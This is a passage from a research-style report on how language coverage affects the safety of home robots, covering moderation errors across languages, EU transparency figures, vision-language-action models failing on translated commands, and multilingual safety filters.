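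Training data also underrepresents the way people actually write. Elswah found too few examples of code-switching and of Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numbers. For Kiswahili, developers had trouble keeping up with Sheng, a fast-changing mixed language popular with young people. Tamil collections contained a lot of government documents and classical literature but too little everyday language, which people often type in Latin letters. A robot maker that relied on these collections would have plenty of formal Tamil but few sentences a parent would say while cooking.

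More data may not solve the whole problem. Language models split text into short pieces called tokens, usually based on how often letters appear together. The developers said this works well for English but often cuts words in the wrong places in languages that pack a whole phrase into one word. The Quechua word "rimanqakuma", for example, combines "speak", a future marker and an ending for emphasis. One linguist reported much better results in Quechua after switching to a method that split words according to grammar.

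Splitting words badly could matter for safety where the "not" is inside the verb. In Kiswahili, "usiwashe jiko" means "don't light the stove", and the syllable "si" makes it a prohibition. Without "si", the phrase becomes "uwashe jiko", a polite order to light the stove. Splitting "usiwashe" into "us", "iwa" and "she" would hide the "si", and a model would have to learn the whole word's meaning from examples. The developers mostly discussed models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which are much older than today's best language models, so newer ones may handle such words better.

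Some users took advantage of the gaps. Tamil speakers put asterisks or spaces inside words, and some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua because they thought platforms would remove the same message in Spanish. Filters can also flag harmless uses of a familiar phrase. Content creators in the Maghreb noticed that Instagram hid comments containing "Allahu Akbar" (God is great), which people use in prayer or to express joy. One developer thought that models had learned from Western news to link the phrase with terrorism. A guard model with the same association might block a harmless order if the speaker exclaims "Allahu Akbar" while giving it.

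### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

The CDT researchers had to rely mainly on what people told them, whereas BSR, a business network and consultancy, had access to Meta's internal data. Meta commissioned BSR to examine its moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, after the company's Oversight Board asked for an independent review. BSR published its findings in September 2022.

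It found that Meta wrongly removed some content and left up some that broke its rules in both languages. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and probably left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One likely reason is that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. Language was only one cause, because Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which partly follow US law, also affected Palestinians more.

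A company can treat speakers of two languages unequally by building a filter for only one language. If a robot maker added a filter for Arabic but not for Hebrew, Arabic speakers would probably get more refusals and Hebrew speakers less protection. A test that counted only refusals would make the Hebrew version look better.

BSR also suspected that Meta's Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and that posts had gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Reviewers' decisions serve as training data, so their misunderstandings could have caused more classifier errors. BSR listed both problems as possible causes for Meta to investigate. It gave no error rates, because nobody knew how much content in each country broke the rules and because the internal data was not good enough to publish.

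Meta (2025) says it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. In November 2024 it launched a system that identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Elswah did her interviews between March and May 2024, so her account of Arabic moderation at Meta may be out of date. Meta expects the new system to reduce errors but has given no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much it has helped.

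### What the European error rates can show

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format, which the largest platforms must publish twice a year.

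Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight platforms for July to December 2025. The table gives each platform's overall results. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. The miss rate is 100% minus recall.

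| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | How it broke the figures down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | By country |
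| YouTube, user posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
| Pinterest | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% | Not at all |

Only half of the platforms gave figures by language. Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn, which they also describe as reporting by country.

Facebook's row shows a system that is almost perfectly accurate but misses nearly half of the rule-breaking posts. Both can be true if such posts are rare. Suppose that 100 posts in a million break the rules. With Facebook's figures, the system would catch 52 of them, miss 48 and wrongly flag about two harmless posts. That makes about 50 errors in a million, or 99.995% accuracy.

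Dangerous orders are also rare in homes. A family that gives its robot 20 orders a day will give it 7,300 in a year. If ten of those were dangerous, a filter that never blocked anything would still be right 99.9% of the time, so a robot maker that advertised only its filter's accuracy would tell the family almost nothing about safety.

Other rows are harder to explain. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user posts and 99.96% for advertisements, so it may have measured the two in different ways. Snapchat's figures of 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same set of posts. With that recall and precision, its system would catch 950 of every 1,000 rule-breaking posts, miss 50, and wrongly flag about 61 harmless ones. Its accuracy on those 1,061 posts would be about 90%, and including harmless posts that it correctly left alone could only raise that figure.

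Such differences are possible because the DSA doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, identify three ways a platform could meet the requirement. It could have people recheck a sample of its decisions, which costs money but gives an independent check. It could count how many decisions it reversed after complaints, in which case rejecting more complaints would improve its score. Or it could just describe its accuracy in words.

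Complaints reveal many errors, but a low number of complaints in a language doesn't mean that the filter for that language works well. Agarwal and colleagues cite Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People complain only if they notice a decision, know how to object and think it worth the trouble. Someone who reads the platform's language poorly may do none of these.

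Users can also take disputes to an outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers content that platforms left up as well as content they removed. Euronews (2026) reported that the centre disagreed with the platforms in 70% of 1,400 cases about reported hate speech that the platforms had left up. People chose which cases to bring, and the hate speech complaints came mainly from France, Belgium and Italy, so the 70% figure is not a general miss rate and is weak evidence about smaller languages.

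Counts of moderators by language are also flawed, partly because a moderator who knows three languages can appear three times. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese moderators also handled posts from outside the EU. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. None of these counts shows how many posts each person reviews or whether the person knows the dialect.

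The biggest gap for multilingual homes is in the reporting categories. Platforms don't have to report on Arabic, Turkish or Tamil because these are not official EU languages, even though many European families speak them. The required breakdown also has no separate category for dialects or mixed-language posts. Country figures are even less useful, because the total for Germany would hide errors in a Turkish-German post from Berlin. Snapchat reported by country partly because it does not generally track the language of posts.

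### What makers of home devices disclose

The DSA's moderation reports cover online services such as social media, so they contain no error rates for a robot's command filter. Families have to rely on what device makers choose to publish.

According to Google's help page *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses*, the filter is "only available in some countries and languages", but the page does not list them. Home Assistant, an open-source system for controlling household devices, lets one voice device run two assistants, each with its own wake word and language. Roblox, an online gaming platform, has published a classifier for moderating voice chat and listed the languages it supports. The classifier is not a home product, but it shows that a company can publish the language coverage of a spoken filter.

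| System | What the company says about languages | What a multilingual family would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Google's response filter | It works in some countries and languages | Which ones, and what happens when someone mixes a covered language with another |
| Home Assistant | One device can have two assistants with different languages | Whether either assistant understands a sentence that mixes the two |
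| Roblox's voice classifier | It supports the languages on a published list | How its error rates differ between languages, dialects and mixtures |

Google's filter limits what the assistant says about sensitive topics, such as violence or explicit content. It does not restrict what connected devices may do, so it would not stop one from turning on a stove. A family could reasonably misread "filter" as protection against dangerous commands.

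The filter also depends partly on recognising people's voices. Children under 18 always get filtered answers if they have set up Voice Match, the feature that identifies speakers. Under the least strict setting, everyone else gets unfiltered answers, including children who have not set up Voice Match. Google warns that the filter makes mistakes and tells parents to supervise. Parents who don't know whether the filter covers their home language can't judge how closely to supervise.

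Home Assistant's design suits a home where each person mostly sticks to one language. The grandmother could call the Spanish assistant by one name, and her grandson could call the English one by another. The design works less well for a mixed-language command like "No prendas la stove", because the wake word selects one language for the whole sentence. A recogniser set to Spanish alone might lose "stove", just as some English-only systems lost the other language in the tests by Mansoor and colleagues. In an emergency, the grandmother might also use the wrong name or no name at all.

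Roblox's classifier analyzes voice chat audio directly, so it avoids some transcription errors. But it looks for abusive speech, so it could miss a calm but dangerous order, such as one to leave a pan on the heat. A language can also be listed as supported even if the classifier works much worse in it than in English, so the list doesn't show that coverage is equal.

A robot maker would need to publish separate language lists for at least the recogniser, the planner and the safety filter. A robot that could follow orders in Tamil but had a safety filter that worked only in English would be more dangerous for a Tamil-speaking family than a robot that understood no Tamil.

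### How far does the comparison with social media go?

Platforms can often correct their mistakes by restoring posts after complaints, as they have done millions of times under the DSA. A correction can still come too late, such as when a post about a protest reappears after the protest has ended. BSR also found that penalties for wrongly removed posts stayed on the accounts of people who had not appealed. But if a home robot pours hot oil onto the floor, an appeal can't undo the spill or help anyone standing nearby.

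Robots also have much less time than moderators. A hurried moderator has 20 seconds to look at a video, while one of the speech-driven robot models described earlier started moving after about a tenth of a second. A maker could add a delay before risky actions. A family would probably accept a delay before the robot lights a burner, but not every time it picks up a towel.

Outsiders can study moderation because platforms leave a large public record. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined filed about 630 million explanations of moderation decisions in six months. These records are full of gaps, which researchers found by comparing them with the companies' own reports. When a home robot misunderstands an order, there is normally no public record. The maker may have a log and the family may remember what happened, but outsiders would not know whether Tamil-speaking homes had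 more accidents than English-speaking ones. Publishing recordings from homes would seriously invade privacy, so makers would have to release totals by language instead.

People giving orders to a home robot usually have different aims from social media users, too. Many social media users disguise their words to get past a filter. The grandmother wants the robot to understand her, and she will probably repeat or reword an order if it doesn't. A child playing a prank or an abusive partner, for example, may still try to misuse a robot. But much of the platforms' difficulty comes from users trying to evade filters, which would be less common in a home.

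A home robot's greatest advantage over a platform may be that it has so few speakers. A platform must handle "qar'a" for everyone from Morocco to the Gulf, while a robot may hear it from only four or five people and could learn that they are Algerian and mean a bottle. JamiiForums gets some of this benefit by having moderators work in their native language, and a family is far smaller than any forum. The robot could still misunderstand a Tunisian visitor, especially if it had learned to assign very high confidence to the family's meaning.

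A robot can also ask for clarification when a command is unclear, whereas a platform can't wait for the author of every unclear post to explain it. The robot can hold up a bottle and say "This one?" before moving towards the oven. This takes a few seconds and works even when the robot has learned little about the dialect. However, the robot must detect its own uncertainty, which the Algerian family's robot might not do when a Tunisian guest asks it to put the qar'a in the oven.

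## What does the robot do when it misunderstands the language of a command?

In simulation, a robot that gets a command in a language it handles poorly often carries out a different task. In one case, a French command to turn on the stove led a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate. A filter that checks the wording of commands can't prevent this, because the command is harmless and the error occurs later, when the vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the words into movement.

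A robot that misunderstands a command may do nothing, complete a task that nobody asked for, or stop halfway, for example with a full pan in its gripper. Roughly, doing nothing is a harmless failure and completing the wrong task is a hazardous one, but doing nothing can be dangerous after "turn off the stove", and putting a bowl on the wrong plate usually hurts no one. Most studies report only a success rate, which counts all of these outcomes as the same failure.

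### Two tests with translated commands

Two studies from June 2026 tested VLAs on translated commands. Both used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects such as bowls, bottles and drawers. In three of the four task groups (Spatial, Object and Long), the robot can often work out the task from the objects in view. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the command.

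Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated the commands into Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. They gave them to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the two models that Karne and Balaji tested in English, and changed nothing else. The table gives success rates, with the lowest and highest results among the nine languages:

| Task group | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, other languages | π0.5, English | π0.5, other languages |
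|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 49.2–64.0% | 97.8% | 67.8–75.4% |
| Object | 98.4% | 73.2–97.8% | 98.8% | 67.8–80.8% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 6.4–15.2% | 97.6% | 11.4–16.8% |
| Long | 94.5% | 65.0–84.4% | 93.4% | 70.8–77.6% |
| Average | 97.1% | 50.8–65.3% | 96.9% | 55.4–61.2% |

The averages, which exceed 50%, greatly overstate how many commands the models understood. In Spanish, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.8% of the Object tasks but only 11.2% of the Goal tasks, close to the 10% a robot would score by picking one of the ten Goal tasks at random. The Object tasks require hardly any language. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT received no instruction and still completed 98.2% of the Object tasks, but only 10.0% of the Goal tasks. *LangForce* (2026) reports similar results for a vision-only model, 99.6% and 9.8%.

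A kitchen is more like the Goal group than the others, because the stove, the pan and the bowl are all in view at once and a family could ask the robot to do any of a dozen things with them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English*, tested twelve models in Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. They also ran every task with no instruction, and with mixed commands in which a language model had replaced one to three nouns or verbs of the translation with English words. A French example of this kind would be "Allume la stove" (turn on the stove). The table gives success on the Goal tasks for five of the models:

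| Model | English | French | French with English words | Arabic | Arabic with English words | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.0% | 10.0% | 54.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 9.5% | 66.0% | 8.5% | 60.5% | 9.0% |
| ABot-M0 | 97.5% | 9.5% | 70.5% | 10.5% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 96.5% | 50.0% | 75.5% | 9.0% | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-π | 97.0% | 7.0% | 59.0% | 15.5% | 52.0% | 6.0% |

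Most of these models performed about as well with no instruction as with a command in French or Arabic. OpenVLA-OFT scored exactly 10.0% in all four languages and with no instruction. An arm that performed the same one of the ten tasks every time would get that score, but Chen and colleagues do not report which tasks the model performed.

Some models still completed many tasks in some languages other than English. Qwen3-VL-π completed 86.5% of the Goal tasks in Chinese, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the Chinese text in its base model's training data. That explanation does not cover Cosmos Policy, which completed half of the tasks in French even though they class it among the models trained mainly on English.

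OpenVLA-OFT's average loss over all four groups was 28 to 30 points in Chen and colleagues' study and 32 to 46 in Dong and colleagues' study. Much of the difference comes from the Spatial tasks, and the reason is unclear. The two studies' results are close on the Goal tasks, which are the better test of language.

### What the mixed commands leave out

Using English for a command's key words restored much of the success lost in other languages. This raised π0.5's French score from 9.5% to 66.0%, still 28 points below its English score. A robot would therefore seem more likely to carry out a French command that uses "la stove" instead of "la cuisinière".

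That is probably true of orders to do something, but the reverse may be true of orders not to. A model that picks up only "stove" from "No prendas la stove" ("Don't turn on the stove") might choose a task that involves the stove, and one of the ten Goal tasks is turning it on. A model that recognised nothing might be less likely to choose that task, because it could also choose any of the other nine. None of the ten Goal commands forbids anything, so these scores don't measure how a VLA handles a prohibition in any language.

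Chen and colleagues also mixed languages in only one direction, putting English words into sentences in other languages but never a Spanish or Arabic noun into an English sentence. "Put the bowl on the estufa" could be harder for these models, since the Spanish word specifies where the arm should go.

### The stove and the bowl

In the French stove case, Qwen3-VL-π received a translation of "turn on the stove" but put the bowl on the plate, which is another of the ten tasks in the same scene. Chen and colleagues attribute the mistake to a failure to understand the instruction, made worse by a scene that looks nearly the same for every task. They chose the case as an illustration and don't say how often this swap occurred. The model's success rate in French was 7.0%.

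Suppose the same thing happened in a home, with hot soup in the bowl and a toddler beside the table. A filter on movements would detect only an arm lifting a bowl onto a plate, which is ordinary work for a kitchen robot, so it would have no more grounds than a text guard to stop the robot. Only comparing the movement with the original order could reveal the mismatch. The guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested make this kind of comparison for software agents, but some of the guards' decisions also changed with the language of the request.

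Chen and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, in which the model seems to recognise the object but can't finish the task. A model called Qwen2.5-FAST was told in Chinese to put the cream cheese in the basket. It moved toward the cheese but never got it into the basket, which is a nearly harmless failure when the object is cheese.

### Does the robot stop, or do something else?

Neither of the June studies measured how often a failure was hazardous. Dong and colleagues came closest, sorting 100 failed runs by the first action that went wrong beyond recovery. The arm went wrong while moving to its target in 53 runs, while grasping an object in 18, and while turning or toggling a control such as a knob in only 7. Heading for the wrong target could well be the start of a hazardous failure, but the count doesn't show what the arm went on to do.

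In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on English commands and machine-made Greek ones. They ran it 100 times in each language on the Goal tasks and recorded which of the ten tasks was complete when each run finished. In Greek, 82% of the failures (42 of the 100 runs) ended with the robot having completed a different task. In English, none of the failures ended that way, because the robot attempted the right task and fumbled it.

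In 29 of the 42 cases where the arm did the wrong task, it put the bowl on top of the cabinet. It did this eight times when told in Greek to put the wine bottle there.

These figures come from one training run of one model. The English half of the comparison is also weak evidence. The model succeeded in 96.4% of English runs in the main evaluation, so 100 runs would contain only about four failures, and "none of four" is too small a sample to show much. The Greek half is stronger evidence, but it concerns a robot that had already learned some Greek.

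Larger numbers are available for English. Fang and colleagues took scenes in which each model had learned one task and asked for a different, feasible one. They counted how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one anyway:

| Model | New task completed | Old task completed instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

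The models faced no language barrier here, but they had not practised the instructions in that scene. Seeing the familiar object seems to have been enough to trigger the familiar task. When Fang and colleagues removed that object from one set of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. If the model also fails to follow a sentence in a foreign language, the same tendency to perform the familiar task would explain the Greek results.

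When the words of a command stop influencing what these models do, they often fail in hazardous ways, but not always. On SimplerEnv, a second set of simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues found that four models almost never completed the intended task without an instruction, so they evidently did not guess it from the scene. It is unknown whether they stood still or did something else.

### Why another language changes the movement

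A VLA converts a command into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it chooses a movement. Chen and colleagues compared these representations for the same commands in five languages. In Qwen3-VL-π, the English and Chinese representations were close together, and those for the other languages were much further away. In π0.5, all four other languages were far from English. Success rates followed the same pattern, with π0.5 completing only 16.0% of the Goal tasks in Chinese. The part of the model that produces movements was trained on representations of English sentences, so the representation of a French sentence may be unlike any in its training. The link between distance and failure is only a correlation, but training that brings the representations closer together also narrows the gap in success between languages, which supports this explanation.

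Dong and colleagues add that language matters more at some moments than at others. They estimated how strongly the next movement depends on the command and on the camera image:

language sensitivity = average effect of a piece of the command ÷ average effect of a piece of the image

Here "effect" means how much the predicted movement would change if the input changed slightly. The ratio was high at the steps where translated commands differed most from English ones inside the model. This fits the 53 failures on the way to the target, because the robot needs the words to determine where to move its arm. Once it has hold of an object, the camera images can guide much of the remaining movement.

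The explanation fits π0.5 better than OpenVLA-OFT. When Dong and colleagues shifted the representations towards English at the sensitive steps, π0.5's success rate on the Goal tasks rose to between 52% and 62%, depending on the language, but OpenVLA-OFT's stayed between 11% and 16%.

The last possible cause is the action head, the part of a VLA that outputs movements. Chen and colleagues tested four action head designs on the same base model, Qwen3-VL. FAST outputs movements as a sequence of coded units, much as a language model outputs words. GR00T and π build up a whole movement through a separate network. In French, the FAST version lost 71 points on average and the GR00T version lost 33. They conclude that GR00T and π handle unfamiliar representations better.

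Part of that advantage may come from the GR00T version being better at guessing the task from the scene. With no instruction, it still completed 64.5% of the Spatial tasks, compared with 12.5% for FAST. On the Goal tasks in French, where guessing doesn't help, the two were almost level, at 10.5% and 7.5%. A developer who chose GR00T for its higher average could end up with a robot that is more likely to act without understanding the command, which is the worse fault in a home.

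### How far do these results apply to a home?

Both June studies took place entirely in simulation. Fang and colleagues also tested a real arm running π0.5, after training it on 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and at most one of each alternative. The arm also tended to follow the scene instead of the words. With a cube that was absent from training, for example, this caused four of its five failures. All of these commands were in English, so the results for translated commands still haven't been tested on a physical robot. Neither June study included the software of a home robot on sale.

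Machine translation preserved the meaning of the commands that Dong and colleagues tested. When they translated the commands back into English, the models' predictions matched those for the original wording 98% to 99% of the time. But translated wording can differ from everyday speech. One of their Spanish commands begins with "coloque", a formal word for "place", where most parents would say "pon". In the Greek study, the training translation of "stove" was a word that also means "kitchen", while a second translator chose the everyday word for a hob ring. Real household speech may therefore be harder for these models than the tests suggest.

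A more serious objection is that VLAs are brittle even in English. OpenVLA-OFT's failures in Karne and Balaji's tests were an early sign. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that rewords English commands without changing the task. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), models that complete 97% to 99% of the standard Goal tasks complete only 46% to 76% with the new wording. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports 51% to 82% for another group of models. The problem may therefore be unfamiliar sentences in general, of which French commands are only one kind.

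Rewording clearly explains some of the loss, but translation usually lowers scores far more. On the Goal tasks, Dong and colleagues' two models fell to between 6% and 17% in other languages, well below any of those scores for reworded English. Kirouane and colleagues compared the two effects using one training recipe, run three times. New English phrasing lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and replacing nouns with synonyms, such as "hob" for "stove", lowered them by 4.7. New Greek phrasing lowered them by 23.3 points, even though the model had trained on Greek and the Greek rewording changed fewer of the key nouns. A family would find that the robot obeys one Greek phrasing of a command but not another, while the English speakers in the house can phrase commands more or less as they like.

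It is also unclear whether rewording an English command causes hazardous failures. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) notes that LIBERO-Para attributes most failures to the robot misidentifying the task, but cites other work in which the robot's success rate fell even though it still chose the right object.

Scores for less common languages can also be unstable. When Kirouane and colleagues repeated the same training from different random starting points, success in Greek was 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2%, while success in English changed by only one point. The spread shrank to 2.4 points on a set of ninety tasks, so much of it came from having only ten. Chen and colleagues tested one released version of each model, so a 20-point difference between two models in Russian could be partly due to chance. A manufacturer that checked each software update only in English could miss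 a large improvement or decline in how well the robot follows commands in Greek.

The results on the larger set were also less encouraging about how much Greek the model had learned. It completed 62.5% of the tasks when the commands were in English and 27.4% when they were in Greek. It still completed 20.5% when the Greek command was for a different task, so understanding Greek added only about seven points. Every manufacturer could run this wrong-command test cheaply, and without it the 27.4% would look like a modest success.

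All of these commands were written, and none was in a dialect. A speech recogniser's mistakes would add to the losses described here. Results might also be worse for Egyptian speakers than the figures for Arabic, and worse for Bavarian speakers than they would be in a test of standard German.

### When a language model interprets the command first

Results differ greatly when a large language model interprets the command before the robot moves. In *ReLI*, Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025) tested such a system in 140 languages, including creoles and endangered languages. They ran 130 tasks in each language, in simulation and with a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. GPT-4o interprets the command, and a set of rules turns its output into actions from a fixed list, such as moving forward, turning or pausing. If a plan has several steps, the robot asks the user to approve it before starting.

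On average, the system interpreted and carried out more than 90% of commands correctly:

| Language | Commands interpreted correctly | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.6% | 2.10 s |
| Spanish | 99.2% | 2.12 s |
| Yoruba | 96.2% | 2.17 s |
| Arabic | 92.3% | 2.27 s |
| Hausa | 91.5% | 2.23 s |
| Serbian | 87.7% | 2.76 s |

The gap between languages is small compared with the collapse in the VLAs' performance, but a family would still notice it. At 20 commands a day, an English-speaking family would see a misinterpretation about every twelve days, while a Serbian-speaking family would see two or three a day.

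The robots in ReLI had easier tasks. They drove to places, described what they saw and answered questions, but did not pick anything up. Nwankwo and colleagues accepted small errors in distance or speed, which matter little when a robot is driving down a corridor but matter more when it is pouring hot water. They also generated most of the non-English commands with another OpenAI model, and GPT-4o may interpret that model's phrasing more easily than a native speaker's. However, 20 people fluent in some of the languages also tried the system.

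ReLI suggests that the language barrier is largely in the VLA, and that a planner could get around it by rewriting "Allume la cuisinière" as "turn on the stove", the exact sentence the VLA was trained on. ReLI doesn't show that a robot can cook in 140 languages. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same effect within English, where a planner handles rewordings before they reach the part that moves the arm. Neither of the June studies tested this with its translated commands.

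A planner of this kind changes both the number and the type of mistakes the robot makes. If it misreads the French, it will give the VLA a fluent English instruction for the wrong task, which the VLA will probably carry out competently. But because the instruction is text, a filter or a person can at least check it before the arm moves.

The planner also needs a usable transcript. GPT-4o handled typed Yoruba with little trouble, but the speech recognisers that Okocha and Grant tested got nearly all the Yoruba words wrong in speech that mixed languages.

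## Which safeguards hold up when the language is not well covered?

Safeguards hold up best when they check something other than the speaker's words, such as the robot's plan, the movement of its arm or the state of the room. These safeguards still depend partly on language, because another component has to turn the speech into a plan, and a safe plan may not be the one the speaker asked for. Language-based remedies can help a good deal, but mostly in languages that already have plenty of text or good translation software.

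### Translating into English before filtering

A robot maker with a good English filter could translate every command into English and filter the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta's research group FAIR, compares this with filtering the original text. It tests both methods on ten collections of toxic and harmless text in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people, and measures how reliably each method scores toxic text above harmless text.

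Translating text before filtering it worked better than filtering it in the original language in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language filter was trained on a different kind of text from the test, as would usually be the case for household commands. When that filter was trained on the same kind of text as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages. A maker with its own labelled recordings of commands spoken in Turkish kitchens might therefore do better with a Turkish filter. The 13-of-16 result also favours translation slightly, because the researchers picked the best of many pairings of translator and filter. When they used the same multilingual filter for both methods, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages.

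Translation helped most in languages with a lot of online text and good translation software, so it helps least in the languages where families need it most. Some chat models also refused to translate toxic text. Extra training on translation reduced the refusals but sometimes made detection worse in low-resource languages. If a robot's translator refuses, the filter has nothing to check, and the robot should treat the missing translation as a reason to stop.

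*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can change a sentence's meaning, especially in dialect and mixed-language text. If the translator dropped the "No" from "No prendas la stove" ("Don't turn on the stove"), the command would pass both an English filter and a second filter on the original, because both versions sound harmless.

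Translation also takes time. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) tested two models that translate spoken commands from nine European languages into English. The faster one averaged about four seconds per command.

### Training on the missing languages

A maker can instead train the filter on the languages its customers speak. Filters vary widely in the languages they officially cover, and *PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight for Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In *SingGuard* (2026), 96% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged in one multilingual set were unsafe, but it caught only 58% of the unsafe prompts in that set. On a second set, of real toxic prompts, it caught 29%.

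Newer guards list more languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the reported coverage is 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but much of the training data is machine-translated from English. Such data can leave out the way people write. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the translator was told to put Hindi in its own script and "never Romanized Hinglish", meaning Hindi mixed with English in Latin letters. A speech recogniser that romanises Hindi would therefore give the guard text unlike this training data.

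For languages with no safety data, *CREST* (2025) proposes sorting 100 languages into groups of similar ones and training a filter on 13 well-resourced languages chosen from across the groups. The filter then has to apply what it learned to the remaining languages. A maker would not need to build data for every language but would still have to test each one. Kabir and colleagues' small Bangla classifier missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any written form, which suggests that direct training can work very well on text that resembles the training data.

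Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, report a large improvement on mixed text, though in a task unrelated to safety. Their models sorted customer messages into billing, technical or other. The 156 mixed messages combined English with romanised Hindi, with Spanish or with romanised Arabic. The table gives the share sorted correctly, before and after training on the sorting task:

| Messages | English model, before | English model, after | Multilingual model, before | Multilingual model, after |
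|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi-English | 74% | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| Spanish-English | 94% | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| Arabic-English | 88% | 100% | 73% | 98% |
| All mixed | 84.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 96.2% |
| Twelve languages, unmixed | 61.2% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 96.6% |

Khan and Kumar K S describe no mixed-language messages in the training data, so practice with mixed language may not explain the rise from 79.5% to 96.2%. The English model reached the same 96.2% while still failing on about a quarter of the unmixed messages. The models seem to have learned the task more than the languages, so training on household commands might help with mixed speech even before anyone collects mixed examples.

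We can learn little about prohibitions from this result, however. Khan and Kumar K S chose a task in which the correct department depends only on a message's topic, so "Turn on the stove" and "Don't turn on the stove" would go to the same one. Another limitation is that a language model wrote all the messages and no native speaker reviewed them.

### Teaching the robot's own model more languages

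Better language coverage in the VLA, the model that moves the robot, would reduce wrong movements. Chen and colleagues, who measured how badly VLAs follow translated commands, also tried to fix the problem. They translated the questions in 50,000 question-and-answer items about photographs into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic, then trained a VLA on the items alongside its robot tasks.

Their method, Multilingual Principal Component Alignment (MPCA), adds a penalty for each translated sentence whose internal representation differs from that of the English original:

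penalty = weight × (1 − similarity of the two representations)

MPCA compares only the main directions in which the representations vary, which leaves the model free to store other information about each language. The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over four groups of tasks and for the Goal group alone:

| Language | All tasks, before | All tasks, with MPCA | Goal tasks, before | Goal tasks, with MPCA |
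|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.3% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Chinese | 89.1% | 90.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| French | 62.3% | 89.5% | 10.5% | 77.5% |
| Russian | 56.5% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| Arabic | 59.3% | 90.8% | 22.5% | 92.0% |

The Goal results are more impressive because the robot can't guess those tasks from the scene. Multilingual training without the penalty generally reduced performance somewhat in English and Chinese, so keeping English at 95.3% is also an achievement.

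MPCA needs translated questions about photographs, which are much cheaper than new robot demonstrations in each language. But Chen and colleagues tested it only in the languages they had trained it on, using translated commands and no mixed-language ones. Nobody knows whether it would help with Egyptian Arabic or with mixed commands such as "Allume la stove". MPCA also makes a robot better at following dangerous commands, so the safety filter should cover a new language before the VLA does.

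### Some commands are unsafe only in a particular room

Even a filter that handled Spanish perfectly would have trouble with "Prende la stove" (turn on the stove), because the order is safe when the burner is clear and dangerous when a dishcloth is on it. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied this problem in factory machines, where "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when a protective light beam is clear and dangerous when something is blocking it.

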